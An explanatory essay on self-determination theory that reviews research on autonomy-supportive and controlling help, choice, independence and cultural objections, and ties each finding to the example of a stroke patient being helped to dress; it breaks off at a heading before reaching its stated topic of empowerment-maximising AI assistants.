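# Autonomy-supportive and controlling help: the human evidence, and what it implies for AI assistants built to maximise empowerment

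## Kinds of help and the basics of self-determination theory

Help is anything one person does to make a task or a decision easier for another. Some kinds of help leave people acting willingly and able to do more than before, while others leave them tense, passive or dependent on the helper. Psychologists have studied the difference in schools, families, workplaces and health care. Much of this work uses the vocabulary of self-determination theory, an account of human motivation. The American psychologist Edward Deci began the theory in the early 1970s and then developed it with his colleague Richard Ryan.

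Suppose Ana is recovering from a stroke that weakened her right arm, and over several weeks four people help her dress in the morning. The first lays her clothes within reach and waits. The second teaches her to dress with one hand, putting her weak arm into the sleeve first. The third dresses her. The fourth lays out the same clothes in the same place as the first, but whenever Ana hesitates, he sighs and mentions how early he got up for her.

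The help these people give Ana raises three separate questions: who does the task, who decides about it, and how the helper influences her. Ranking the helpers by how much they do for her would mix these questions up.

| Helper | Who puts the clothes on | Who decides | How the helper influences Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Ana | Ana, except perhaps which clothes | Makes the task reachable, then holds back |
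| Teaches | Ana | Ana, if she wanted the lesson | Shows her a method and comments on her attempts |
| Dresses her | The helper | Usually the helper | Hardly needs to, since the task gets done anyway |
| Uses guilt | Ana | Ana, in name | Makes hesitation feel shameful |

The answers vary independently. On mornings when she has physiotherapy, Ana may ask someone to dress her so that she can save her strength, and the helper then does all the dressing while Ana makes the decisions. The helper who waits while Ana dresses herself may have picked the blue cardigan without asking. Someone watching without sound could hardly tell the helper who waits from the one who uses guilt, because in both cases Ana puts on her own clothes.

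Some researchers want AI assistants to maximise a person's empowerment, a mathematical measure of how much that person's actions can influence what happens next. Would such an assistant give the kind of help that people do well with?

### Where the theory came from

Comparing kinds of help requires an account of what it means to do well under help, and self-determination theory offers the most developed one. The theory started with pay rather than help. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how behaviourism still dominated psychology around 1970. Behaviourists explained action by external rewards and punishments. They expected payment to add to whatever interest a person already had in an activity, and the person to drift back to the old level once the payments stopped.

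Deci, then a doctoral student, expected a drop below the old level. He drew on the psychologist Richard de Charms, who had distinguished between feeling like the origin of one's actions and feeling like a pawn that outside forces push around. Someone who earns money for solving puzzles may come to see the money as the reason for solving them, and lose interest when the payments stop.

To test this, Deci had 24 students arrange three-dimensional puzzle pieces to match drawings, in three sessions on different days. In the second session he offered one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the middle of the first and last sessions, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could read magazines, work on more puzzles or do anything else they liked, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles. From the first session to the last, that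 time fell much more in the paid group than in the group that was never told about payment.

The statistical evidence was weak. The difference was only marginally significant, the groups differed at the outset, and Ryan and colleagues concede that a leading journal would not print the paper today. In one companion experiment, Deci paid a team of four headline writers at a college newspaper 50 cents a headline for three weeks. After the payments stopped, they hardly got any faster, while an unpaid team kept improving. In the other, praise for doing well kept students' interest up while it declined in the comparison group. A year later, Deci found that paying people simply for turning up did not reduce their interest either.

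Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) strengthened the evidence for this finding by pooling 128 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*. Rewards for engaging in an activity lowered the time people later chose to spend on it by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for completing it by 0.36, and rewards for performing well by 0.28. These are small to moderate effects, and Deci and Ryan had developed the theory being tested. Three years earlier, Robert Eisenberger and Judy Cameron had concluded from their own meta-analysis that the effect was largely a myth. Deci and his co-authors responded by documenting wrong values and misclassified studies in that analysis.

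Deci's findings apply to Ana only in a limited way. A promise of cake would probably get her dressed today, and Deci never denied that rewards work while they are on offer. His experiments tested what happens after the rewards stop, and they used activities that people already found interesting. Buttoning a shirt with one hand is not interesting, so Deci and Ryan still had to explain why anyone does a dull task willingly.

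### Three needs

Their explanation starts from psychological needs. In *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) name three, and define a need as something innate that people must have to grow and stay well, as a plant must have water.

Autonomy is the need to act willingly and endorse what one does, which is different from acting alone. Competence is the need to feel effective and succeed at slightly challenging tasks. Relatedness is the need to care for other people and be cared for in return. The helper who teaches Ana supports her competence most directly. The helper who waits allows her autonomy, but if she cannot yet manage a sleeve, waiting may not help her feel competent. The helper who dresses her may do a lot for relatedness by being warm and chatty.

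The helper who uses guilt sets Ana's need for autonomy against her need for relatedness, because she can keep his goodwill only by doing what he wants. In *Brick by Brick*, Ryan and Deci describe the same conflict in families where parents give affection only when a child meets their standards, so the child has to give up some autonomy to keep the relationship.

Deci and Ryan make the strong claim that nobody develops well if any of the three needs goes unmet, whether or not the person values it. The test of a need is therefore how people fare, not what they say they want. A helper could use this claim to overrule someone. If Ana says she likes it when someone dresses her, a believer in the theory can reply that her competence is suffering anyway. But overruling her would itself thwart her autonomy, so the theory doesn't justify it.

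Evidence that the needs matter outside the United States, where the theory began, comes largely from surveys. *Brick by Brick* cites samples from Peru, China, Belgium and the United States in which satisfaction of each need predicted well-being separately from the other two. Because people reported their need satisfaction and well-being at the same time, these surveys cannot show which causes which. Ryan and Deci also acknowledge that cultures differ in how much they value autonomy and in how people express it.

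### From no motivation to willing action

People can do the same thing for very different reasons, and Deci and Ryan order these reasons by how willingly the person acts. At the bottom is amotivation, the absence of any intention to act. Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, trace it to two sources: a person may feel unable to do the thing, or may see no value or interest in it. Ana might not get dressed because she is sure she will fail to get her arm into the sleeve again, or because nobody is visiting and she sees no reason to bother. A helper would see the same behaviour in both cases, but teaching her to dress would help only in the first.

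The next type is external regulation, in which a person acts because of rewards or punishments from others. Ana gets dressed because the helper will not bring breakfast until she has. This motivation can be powerful, but Deci and Ryan expect it to fade once the helper drops the breakfast rule.

In introjected regulation, people pressure themselves. Ana gets dressed because she would feel ashamed not to, even on a day when no one would know. Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) note that the force compelling an action can lie within a person as well as between people. Deci and Ryan borrow an image from the therapist Fritz Perls, who compared introjection to swallowing a rule whole without digesting it. The helper who sighs is teaching Ana to pressure herself in this way, and unlike a breakfast rule, this will probably last after his visits end. Ryan, Deci and colleagues, in *Building a Science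 of Motivated Persons*, connect introjection with parents whose affection depends on performance, and with harsh self-criticism later on.

External and introjected regulation together make up controlled motivation. In the two types above them, Ana acts for reasons she accepts. In identified regulation, she still finds buttons tedious, but she practises every morning because she believes it will give her back part of her old life. In integrated regulation, the reason also fits with the rest of what she cares about. Ana has always been the neighbour who answers the door to everyone, and she wants to be that person again, which includes getting dressed.

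Intrinsic motivation, at the top, means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Ana might come to enjoy working out a new way to fasten a cuff, but most mornings she will not, and she does not have to. Deci and Ryan count identified, integrated and intrinsic motivation all as autonomous, and they do not expect a well-accepted duty to become enjoyable. Much of what people need help with is tedious, so the shift that matters most for helpers is usually from acting out of shame or for a reward to acting for a reason the person shares.

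A person can have several of the types of motivation on the ladder at the same time. Ana may value the practice, dread the sigh and look forward to breakfast.

### How psychologists measure these things

The most common way to measure these kinds of motivation is to ask people why they do something, such as homework or taking their medicine. In an approach that Ryan and James Connell published in 1989, researchers give people a list of reasons, each standing for a kind of motivation, and people rate how true each reason is for them. Kinds that are next to each other on the ladder correlate more strongly than kinds that are far apart, which is the main evidence that the order is real.

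Researchers often combine the ratings into a single relative autonomy index, which subtracts controlled reasons from autonomous ones and gives more weight to the extremes. Suppose the weights are −2 for external reasons, −1 for introjected, +1 for identified and +2 for intrinsic, and Ana rates each from 1 to 4. If she gives 4, 1, 3 and 3, her index is −8 − 1 + 3 + 6 = 0. If she gives 1, 4, 4 and 1, it is again −2 − 4 + 4 + 2 = 0. With the first ratings, Ana enjoys getting dressed but does it largely for breakfast. With the second, she believes in it and would feel guilty if she didn't do it. Ryan and colleagues warn that each kind of motivation has its own dynamics, which a summary score can hide.

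Questionnaires also depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to report. Ana may call the sighing helper wonderful when he is in the room. A stroke can also damage language, which may leave her unable to answer.

Observers avoid that difficulty by looking at the helper. In classroom research that Ryan and Deci review, Johnmarshall Reeve and Hyungshim Jang chose teacher behaviours in advance and related them to students' reports of their own motivation. Students reported more autonomous motivation when teachers listened and gave hints to those who were stuck, and less when teachers gave orders, told them the answers or used words like "should". Other researchers have interviewed parents at home and had raters score the interviews.

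The visible behaviour of a person who receives help can badly mislead observers. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) imagine a girl whose hard work for a biology exam would delight any observer, but who says afterwards that she felt she had no choice. Ryan and Connell found a similar pattern in schoolchildren. Introjected and identified reasons for schoolwork were both associated with trying hard and with parents' reports that the child was motivated. But introjected reasons were also associated with anxiety and coping badly after failure, and identified reasons with enjoyment, a difference that a parent judging by effort alone would have missed.

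Some researchers also measure bodily signs. Reeve and Ching-Mei Tseng found that students with a controlling teacher had more cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva than students with a neutral one, while students whose teacher supported their autonomy had less. Other signs, such as heart rate, are harder to interpret. A different team found that children's hearts beat faster in the more supportive settings and took this as a mark of engagement.

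The remaining method is the free-choice measure, which Deci took with a stopwatch. The researcher stops asking the person to do the activity, takes away the reward, and times how long the person carries on. For Ana, this would mean seeing what she does on a morning when nobody is coming. The measure records what people do rather than what they say, but they may still feel they ought to perform, as students in the middle of an experiment well might.

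Guilt is a harder problem because it persists after the helper leaves. Deci and Ryan report a 1994 experiment in which people did a boring task. The experimenters varied whether they gave a good reason for the task, whether they acknowledged that it was dull, and whether they stressed choice over control. Each of these made people do more of the task later, when they were free to stop. When the experimenters had used two or three, the people who carried on longest also tended to value the task, enjoy it and feel free. When they had used one or none, the people who carried on longest felt less free and enjoyed it less. Judged only by time spent on the task, both groups would have seemed motivated. The experimenters told them apart with a questionnaire after the free period.

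The stopwatch can also understate motivation. If Ana is still in her nightclothes at noon on the day nobody comes, she may not care about getting dressed, or she may never have learned to do it with one hand.

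## Autonomy, independence and choice

In everyday English, an autonomous person manages without help, so Ana loses a little autonomy whenever someone else does up her buttons. In Deci and Ryan's sense, she loses none if she willingly asked for the help. She gives up independence for those few minutes, which means doing or deciding something without relying on others.

Psychologists have often confused being independent with acting willingly, which has muddled their results. Two teams studied Dutch teenagers using measures they both called "emotional autonomy". In one study, high scorers had more physical complaints and lower moods, but in the other they had higher self-esteem and were less depressed. Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste (2024), in *Autonomy in adolescence*, conclude that the teams had given one name to two different things. Similarly, according to McCurdy, Williams and colleagues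 (2020), in *Measurement of Parental Autonomy Support*, psychologists studying parents have often failed to distinguish encouraging a child to be independent from encouraging a child to act willingly.

The idea of autonomy as independence goes back largely to the psychoanalyst Peter Blos, who held that teenagers must stop idealising their parents and needing their approval. On his account, growing up means losing some closeness with their parents. Deci and Ryan expect no such loss, because they think people act most willingly within relationships that support them.

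A teenager can also become independent too early. In a study that Beyers and colleagues review, 309 adolescents answered questions about independence from their parents at 13, 15 and 17. About half were already as independent at 13 as the others became at 15, and this early group reported more stress and more deviant behaviour. Self-determination theory has no corresponding idea that people can act too willingly too early.

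### Having options and getting one's way

Autonomy does not depend on having many options either. Ana may own only one pair of shoes that she can fasten with one hand and still put them on gladly. If she owned twenty pairs and her daughter winced at all but one, she would have less autonomy despite having more options.

Autonomy is also not the same as getting one's way. Joussemet, Landry and Koestner (2008), in *A Self-Determination Theory Perspective on Parenting*, distinguish supporting a child's autonomy from permissiveness. A boy who would rather not wear a seat belt can buckle it willingly once he understands why his father insists on it. People can also get their way without endorsing what they do. For example, a smoker who is trying to quit gets his way every time he lights up, but he may hate doing it.

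### Willing and unwilling, alone and with help

Since willingness and independence are different things, they can combine in four ways.

| | Ana acts willingly | Ana acts under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **She relies on someone** | She asks a helper to dress her so that she has strength left for her exercises | She lets a helper dress her because he gets cross when she is slow |
| **She relies on herself** | She dresses alone because she wants to live without a helper by summer | She dresses alone because the care agency has cancelled her morning visits |

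*Autonomy in Family Decision Making for Chinese Adolescents* (Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the same combinations with a teenager's holiday plans. She may plan the trip herself because she values doing so, or because nobody is around to help. She may leave the plans to her parents because she trusts their judgement, or because she would feel guilty if she did not.

Forced self-reliance is easy to overlook because it looks like success from outside. This matters a great deal to disabled people, whose helpers and equipment designers often aim for independence. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on assistive technology and disabled people's social lives, published between 2011 and 2025. The papers often used "autonomy" to mean independence. Yet some wheelchair users preferred to have a carer do a task when using the equipment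 took more effort than it was worth. Even someone who gets around alone in a powered wheelchair relies on paved roads, electricity and people who do repairs.

Jang and colleagues would have designers ask whether disabled people get to decide when and on what terms they rely on others, an authority they call relational sovereignty. It is close to autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, but it describes an arrangement between people, whereas autonomy describes how a person acts and experiences her actions. Ana could be content with a timetable that the care agency drew up without asking her. She would then be acting willingly but would still have no say over when her helpers come, and asking her only how she feels about the mornings would not reveal this.

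How it feels to depend on someone also varies with the helper's motives. Ryan and colleagues report that people feel closer and more grateful to helpers who they think are helping willingly. So Ana might happily let a friend dress her but dread the same help from someone who is plainly doing it out of duty.

### Studies that measured both

The best evidence that willingness and independence are separate comes from Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues. In *Conceptualizing Parental Autonomy Support*, they asked adolescents how far their parents encouraged independence and willing action. The two tended to go together, but only the encouragement of willing action was linked to how well the adolescents were doing after accounting for the other.

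Another Belgian study, which Beyers and colleagues summarise, covered 224 young adults with an average age of almost 23. Those who had moved out of their parents' homes were more satisfied with where they lived, and that satisfaction went with higher well-being. Once the researchers accounted for why each person lived where they did, moving out no longer predicted well-being, and living somewhere willingly became the strongest predictor. Moving out may still have helped indirectly by giving people more chance to live as they wanted, since those who had moved out were more likely to be doing so (the correlation was 0.39).

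In *On the Association between Adolescent Autonomy and Psychosocial Functioning*, Van Petegem, Beyers and colleagues gave 707 Belgian students, aged 14 to 20, a list of 20 issues, such as what clothes to wear, whether to smoke and how to talk to their parents. For each issue, the students said who decided, on a scale from "My parents alone" to "I alone". Each student then picked the three issues they decided most independently and rated possible reasons for doing so, such as that it was personally important or that others forced them to. They did the same for the three issues on which they relied most on their parents.

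Chen and colleagues used nearly the same method with 573 adolescents in Shanghai and in Shanggao, a rural area of China. They added school matters to the list and combined each student's reasons into a single score, much like the relative autonomy index. They gave personally valued reasons a weight of 3, guilt and shame −1, and outside pressure −2.

The table gives each measure's association with well-being as a standardised coefficient. A coefficient of 0.26 means that, among students who were alike on the other measures, those who scored one standard deviation higher on that measure reported well-being 0.26 standard deviations higher on average.

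| Link with well-being | Belgian adolescents | Chinese adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding independently, whatever the reason | No reliable link | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Deciding independently and willingly | No reliable link | 0.13 |
| Relying on parents willingly | 0.29 | 0.26 |

In both countries, students who relied on their parents willingly felt better. In Belgium, students who made their own decisions because they valued doing so had closer friendships or romances (0.30). Belgian students pushed into deciding alone reported lower well-being and less intimacy, and those whose parents forced them to comply reported more drinking and rule-breaking (0.28).

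Independence itself was associated with more problem behaviour among the Belgian students (0.33). Van Petegem and colleagues had expected this from earlier research, but the list of issues, which included whether to smoke and whether to hit people, may account for part of it. Teenagers whose parents have no say in whether they hit people probably already have behaviour problems. In other studies the paper reviews, deciding alone about personal matters such as clothes was associated with higher well-being, while deciding alone about moral matters was associated with poorer adjustment.

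In the Chinese study, independence, willingness and gender together explained a modest 12 per cent of the differences in well-being. Students also reported their reasons and their well-being in the same sitting, so a cheerful student may have rated everything more favourably, including his parents. The researchers asked for reasons only about the three issues at each end of a student's list. A student who decided nearly everything alone still had to name three issues on which she relied on her parents, and her reasons for those may be a poor guide to the rest of her life.

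### When choice motivates people

Most experiments on autonomy give some people a choice. In 1978 Miron Zuckerman, Deci and their colleagues put students in pairs. One student chose which puzzles to work on and how to divide the time among them, and the other had to follow the same plan. When both were later free to do what they liked, the students who had chosen spent more time on the puzzles. Because both had worked on the same puzzles for the same amount of time, the researchers could attribute the difference to having a choice.

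Thirty years later, Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson pooled 41 studies of choice. Offering a choice raised intrinsic motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations, and people also tried harder, performed better and felt more competent. The effect was larger in children than in adults. It was also larger when people made two to four choices in a row, and when they got no reward afterwards.

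Part of this measured benefit may be harm that pressure did to the comparison group. Patall and her colleagues found larger effects when the people without a choice were most tightly controlled. If one group picks its own puzzles and an experimenter gives the other group orders, the gap reflects the effects of both the choice and the orders.

Choices that had nothing to do with the task, such as the colour of a pen, raised motivation more than choices between tasks. One explanation is that picking a pen lets people express themselves a little without much thought. If so, choice can raise motivation while giving a person almost no influence over what happens. A helper who lets Ana pick the colour of her towel may make her more willing to wash, even though she has no say in when she washes or who washes her.

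Choosing among someone else's options is different from deciding what to do. Someone who asks Ana whether she wants the blue cardigan or the green one has already assumed that she is getting dressed now. Johnmarshall Reeve, Glen Nix and Diane Hamm tested the difference in 2003. Letting people pick from a set of options did little for their intrinsic motivation, whereas giving them a continuing say over what they did, and for how long, raised it. This fits the experiment with the paired students, who had decided how to spend their time as well as which puzzles to do.

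We can therefore infer little from Patall's average about any particular offer of choice. Ana may not care which cardigan she wears, in which case the choice gives her nothing she values. Or she may suspect that the helper will sigh if she picks the one with small buttons, and feel pushed towards the other even though both are on offer.

### Too many options

In 2000 Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published an experiment that became the standard evidence that, even if choice motivates people, more options do not necessarily motivate them more. They set up a tasting table in a grocery store, sometimes with 24 jams and sometimes with 6. About 60 per cent of passing shoppers stopped at the large display, compared with 40 per cent at the small one. But only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the large display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the small one. In another experiment, students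 could write an essay for extra credit, and more of them did so when they had 6 topics to choose from than when they had 30.

Other researchers had trouble replicating this result. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd pooled 50 experiments and found that the average effect of offering more options was almost exactly zero. The individual results varied a great deal, with more options putting people off in some experiments and helping them in others. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman showed that much of this variation was predictable. Large sets of options caused trouble mainly when the options were hard to compare, the decision itself was difficult, or people did not know beforehand what they liked.

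By this account, even a full wardrobe is probably harmless to Ana, because she has been choosing her own clothes for decades. Choosing among eleven rehabilitation programmes a week after her stroke would be more likely to harm her. She has never done rehabilitation, the programmes differ in ways she cannot judge, and she could lose some of the use of her arm if she chose badly. Someone who narrowed the list to three and explained why might help her more than someone who read her all eleven.

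These experiments measured what people bought, how satisfied they were and whether they chose at all, but not whether they felt pressured. A shopper who walks away from 24 jams may be confused or bored but still acting willingly. Too many options can make a decision harder, which has more to do with the need for competence than the need for autonomy.

### The cultural objection

Deci and Ryan say that everyone needs autonomy, but some psychologists reply that they have mistaken an American ideal for human nature. Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argue that people in Western countries tend to think of themselves as separate individuals who express themselves by choosing, while people in many Asian countries think of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships. For someone who thinks of herself this way, insisting on her own choice may damage what she cares about most, her relationships.

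Iyengar and Lepper supplied the best-known evidence for this view in 1999. They gave anagrams to Anglo-American and Asian American children aged seven to nine in San Francisco. Some children chose which kind of anagram to solve, some had the experimenter choose for them, and some were told that their mothers had chosen. The Anglo-American children solved the most anagrams, and kept at them longest afterwards, when they had chosen for themselves. The Asian American children did best when they believed that their mothers had chosen. In a second experiment, with a computer game for practising arithmetic, Asian American children did best when their own classmates had made the choices.

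Other studies of families had similar results. According to Chen and colleagues, Susie Lamborn and others found that relying on parents' decisions was associated with lower well-being among European American adolescents but with better adjustment among African American adolescents.

Defenders of self-determination theory answer that these studies are about independence. Chen and colleagues suggest that the Asian American children trusted their mothers and willingly accepted their mothers' choices, so they were acting autonomously even though someone else decided. In support of this, the Asian American children did worse when the experimenter, a stranger, chose for them than when they chose for themselves. If simply having someone else decide had motivated them, they should have done as well with the stranger's choice as with their mother's.

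Interviews with Chinese American adolescents, which Chen and colleagues also cite, make the reply more plausible. The adolescents said they made decisions within the limits of their parents' preferences and still regarded them as their own decisions. Some thought their parents knew more, and some took their parents' involvement as a sign of love.

But the theory risks becoming untestable if it can explain any result in this way. When mothers choose for their children, a defender of the theory can say that the children endorsed the choice if they do well and felt controlled if they do badly. Chen and colleagues' reply to Iyengar and Lepper has this weakness because it is a guess, made years after the experiment, about what the children probably felt.

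The solution is to measure willingness separately from how well people do, then test whether the two go together. The Chinese survey did this, and its results could have contradicted the theory. Giving in to parental pressure went with lower well-being (−0.29), although these students had been brought up to respect their parents' wishes and might have been content to give in. Willingness predicted well-being equally well among students who held collectivist values more strongly than average and those who held them less strongly.

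That result also has limits. The students were already fairly independent, averaging 4.12 on a scale where 4 meant that the student decided after talking to the parents. When they did rely on their parents, they rated personally valued reasons at only 2.95 out of 5, though this was higher than their ratings for pressure or guilt. The questionnaires also overlapped. Feeling able to do what interests you is different from feeling full of energy, but a happy student will probably report both.

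Experiments can avoid some of these problems. Xue-hua Bao and Shui-fong Lam published several in 2008, in which Hong Kong fifth-graders either chose their own task or had a mother or teacher choose it for them. Having a choice mattered less to the children who felt close to the adult. Defenders of the theory would predict roughly this, though feeling close to a mother is not quite the same as endorsing what she picks. The result is also evidence against the simplest version of the cultural objection, since all the children were Chinese and they still differed in how much choosing mattered to them.

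The theory's claim that people everywhere do better when they act willingly can therefore be tested. Its account of what makes people willing is much looser. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) defend "universalism without uniformity", the view that everyone needs autonomy but children differ in which of their parents' actions they experience as supportive or controlling. That is surely true, but it means that if a child does badly after their mother chooses for them, a defender can always say the child experienced her choice as controlling. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask the children, before they start the task, how willingly they accepted the choice. If the unwilling children then did as well as the willing ones in any culture, the theory would be wrong about that culture.

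## Autonomy-supportive and controlling help

Ana has had a stroke, and her daughter would like her to do her arm exercises every day. Her daughter could ask what makes them hard to fit in, explain what they do for the shoulder, and let Ana decide when to do them. Or she could remind Ana how much the family has given up since the stroke. Psychologists call the first approach autonomy-supportive and the second controlling. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) distinguishes between promoting someone's choice and pressing that person towards a specific outcome.

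The daughter wants the exercises done either way, so we have to identify her style from what she does rather than her goal.

### What helpers do in each style

The most detailed descriptions come from classrooms. *Why Teachers Adopt a Controlling Motivating Style Toward Students* (Reeve, 2009) describes teachers as controlling when they consider only their own perspective, intrude on what a student is thinking, feeling or doing, and pressure the student until they change. Advice alone is not controlling. If a girl grips her paintbrush awkwardly, her teacher can suggest another grip. But it would be controlling to pull the brush out of the girl's hand without asking why she holds it that way, and order her to hold it differently.

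An autonomy-supportive teacher tries to see the lesson as the student sees it, welcomes the student's thoughts and feelings, and builds the student's ability to direct their own work. Trained observers can score both this style and the controlling style from behaviour. The table applies the behaviours that Reeve lists to someone helping Ana dress.

| | Controlling helper | Autonomy-supportive helper |
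|---|---|---|
| **Source of motivation** | Promises a treat or sets a deadline | Connects dressing with something Ana cares about, such as answering her own door |
| **Reasons** | Tells her to put the weak arm in first | Explains that the weak arm is easier to dress while the shirt is still loose |
| **Language** | "You should", "you have to" | Describes what is going wrong and what she might try |
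| **Pace** | Does up the button when she is slow | Waits while she works it out |
| **Complaints** | Tells her to stop moaning | Agrees that buttons are tedious |

The behaviours in each column tend to occur together. A teacher who gives reasons is usually also patient with slow students and accepts their complaints.

Reeve also distinguishes direct from indirect control. Direct control uses outside pressure, such as orders, deadlines and rewards. Indirect control gets people to put pressure on themselves, by making them feel guilty or ashamed, or by making approval depend on what they do. His example is a teacher who remarks that a good student would revise her paper. The helper who sighs at Ana is also using indirect control, which is how introjection usually develops.

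Indirect control can sound kind. Maarten Vansteenkiste and his colleagues gave fifth- and sixth-graders a text to read and varied the pressure in the instructions. One indirectly controlling instruction was that it was important "for your own good" to read the text carefully. The phrase sounds like a reason, but it doesn't name the benefit, so a child cannot judge whether it is worth having. It implies only that ignoring the advice would be foolish.

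### Less pressure is not the same as more support

Reeve, like most researchers before him, treated the two styles as opposite ends of a single scale. On that view, a helper who stops pressing Ana must be supporting her autonomy more. But a helper can use neither style, or both. One might lay out her clothes and then look at his phone until she has finished, putting no pressure on her but taking no interest in how she is getting on. Another might patiently explain why the weak arm goes in first, then sigh when Ana forgets. Reeve cites research in which teachers typically used both styles within one stretch of teaching, with the controlling behaviour more common.

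Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, tested whether the styles are separate by pooling 238 studies of parents and children, with more than 126,000 participants in 38 countries. They examined autonomy support and what they call psychological control, meaning guilt, threats, harsh punishment and affection that depends on good behaviour. They counted life satisfaction, energy and pleasant feelings as well-being, and depression, anxiety and unpleasant feelings as ill-being.

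Autonomy support correlated with well-being at 0.30, and psychological control correlated with ill-being at 0.26. Parents who support autonomy also tend to be less controlling, so these correlations alone do not show that the styles are distinct. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore estimated the link for each style while holding the other constant.

| | Child's well-being | Child's ill-being |
|---|---|---|
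| **Autonomy support** | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| **Psychological control** | −0.07 (not significant) | 0.20 |

Parents' autonomy support predicted how children were doing even after accounting for parental control, so the two styles are not opposite ends of one scale. Support was also linked more strongly to well-being than to ill-being, while psychological control was linked more strongly to ill-being. If these links are causal, a father who stops making his son feel guilty may make him less anxious without making him much happier. To make him much happier, the father would have to start listening to him and explaining his rules.

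Only 36 of the 238 studies behind this table measured both styles, and only 13 measured both styles and both outcomes. Bradshaw and colleagues used a statistical method that draws on whatever each study reported. The associations are moderate. A correlation of 0.30 means that differences in parents' support account for about 9 per cent of the variation in children's well-being.

The links held about equally in more and less individualistic countries, and in countries that expect more or less deference to authority. This counts against the idea that only Western children benefit from autonomy support. But the researchers left out any region with fewer than five studies of a given link, which excluded Africa, South America and Oceania. The pooled figures also don't show whether the same remark from a mother feels equally controlling in Seoul and in Chicago.

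Much of this research relies on families' descriptions of themselves. Psychological control was linked to ill-being when children, mothers or fathers described the parenting, but the link was not significant when teachers or trained observers did. A depressed teenager may remember his mother as harsher than she was, which would produce a link even if her behaviour had done him no harm. But observers may miss the worst moments, since few parents threaten to withdraw their love in front of a researcher.

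The direction of cause is also uncertain, because about three-quarters of the studies measured parents and children only once. Reeve describes an experiment in which teachers became more controlling when students, who were secretly working with the researchers, sometimes pretended not to pay attention. A child who is already withdrawn could likewise make his parents more controlling. Researchers have to vary controlling behaviour themselves to find out how it affects people.

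### Setting limits without pressure

Reeve distinguishes control from structure, which is clear information about what someone expects of you and how you can achieve it. Reeve thinks that helpers who worry that giving up control means letting people do whatever they like are confusing the two. The opposite of structure is chaos, whereas pressure is one way of enforcing structure. For example, Ana's physiotherapist might forbid her to lift a full kettle with her weak hand. The physiotherapist can be just as strict when she explains that the hand may give way without warning, and admits that it is annoying to wait for someone else to make the tea, as when she pressures Ana by asking whether she wants to end up back in hospital.

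In 1984 Richard Koestner, Richard Ryan and two colleagues tested whether the way an adult sets a limit matters. They asked 44 first- and second-graders to paint a picture. Some had no rules about tidiness. Others heard rules in pressuring language about what they should do and about being good. A third group heard the same rules from an adult who admitted that slopping paint around can be fun and explained that other children would need the materials and the room. Afterwards, the experimenters gave the children free time and watched whether they kept painting.

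Children who heard the pressuring version painted less in their free time, enjoyed painting less, and made less creative pictures than those who heard the sympathetic version. The sympathetic rules did not measurably reduce the children's interest compared with having no rules.

The groups had only about 15 children each, and most young children already like painting. Unlike the pressuring version, the sympathetic one gave a reason, acknowledged the children's feelings and avoided words like "should", so we cannot tell which of these differences protected the children's interest.

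Classroom research also supports the distinction between structure and control. When observers score teachers' natural behaviour, the teachers who support autonomy more also provide more structure, and students rate them the same way. Perhaps this is because supportive teachers explain more, and much of what they explain is what students need to do. Bradshaw and colleagues treat firm, fair rules as separate from psychological control, and note that age-appropriate rules can help children learn self-control.

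### Reasons, feelings and choice

Ten years after the painting study, Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, separated the three ingredients: the reason, the acknowledgement of feelings, and the language of choice rather than pressure. This was the experiment in which people did a boring task, pressing a key whenever a light appeared on a computer screen, and were later free to stop.

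Each ingredient could be present or absent, which made eight versions of the instructions. Each version with a given ingredient had a counterpart without it, so the researchers could estimate each ingredient's effect separately.

Each one made people carry on longer, but people who received only one, or none, tended to carry on without feeling free. So a good reason may not be enough by itself. Ana's daughter could explain very well what the exercises do for the shoulder, but sound as if she will check later. Ana might then do them every day, mainly to avoid having to tell her daughter that she hadn't.

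The analysis grouped people by how many ingredients they received, so someone who got a reason and an acknowledgement was in the same group as someone who got an acknowledgement and a choice. We therefore can't tell whether one pair works better than another. The free period also came straight after the task, so we learn little about whether people keep up dull exercises for months.

In 2017 Rebecca Steingut, Erika Patall and Shannon Trimble pooled 23 experiments and found that giving people a reason for doing a task generally made them value it more.

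### Larger trials in schools and health care

Longer-term evidence comes mostly from schools and clinics. Reeve counted 44 studies of how teachers' styles relate to students' motivation, learning and well-being. Of these, 21 were experiments, and the results almost all favoured autonomy support. A few experiments also included a neutral teacher. Students did better with a supportive teacher than with the neutral one, and worse with a controlling teacher, so support had a benefit beyond avoiding the harm of control. But counting favourable results does not measure the size of the effects, and researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished. Bradshaw and colleagues checked for this bias in the parenting studies and found no sign of it.

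In 2022 Julien Bureau, Joshua Howard and colleagues pooled 144 studies of what motivates students. Teachers' autonomy support predicted students' autonomous motivation more strongly than parents' did. Most of these studies were surveys, and students who already like a subject may think better of its teacher.

Researchers have run more trials in health care. In 2021 Nikos Ntoumanis and colleagues pooled 73 experiments on programmes based on self-determination theory, with aims such as helping people exercise, stop smoking or manage an illness. By the end, the programmes had produced small to medium improvements in health behaviour and small improvements in physical and psychological health. Some of the change in behaviour lasted until follow-up.

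Behaviour improved more in the programmes that most increased people's sense of support and their autonomous motivation. Changes in controlled motivation did not predict improvement. This fits the pattern in families, where removing pressure seems to help less than adding support. However, the programmes also taught skills and tried to build warm relationships with patients, so the improvement cannot be credited to autonomy support alone.

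### Does it matter why someone helps?

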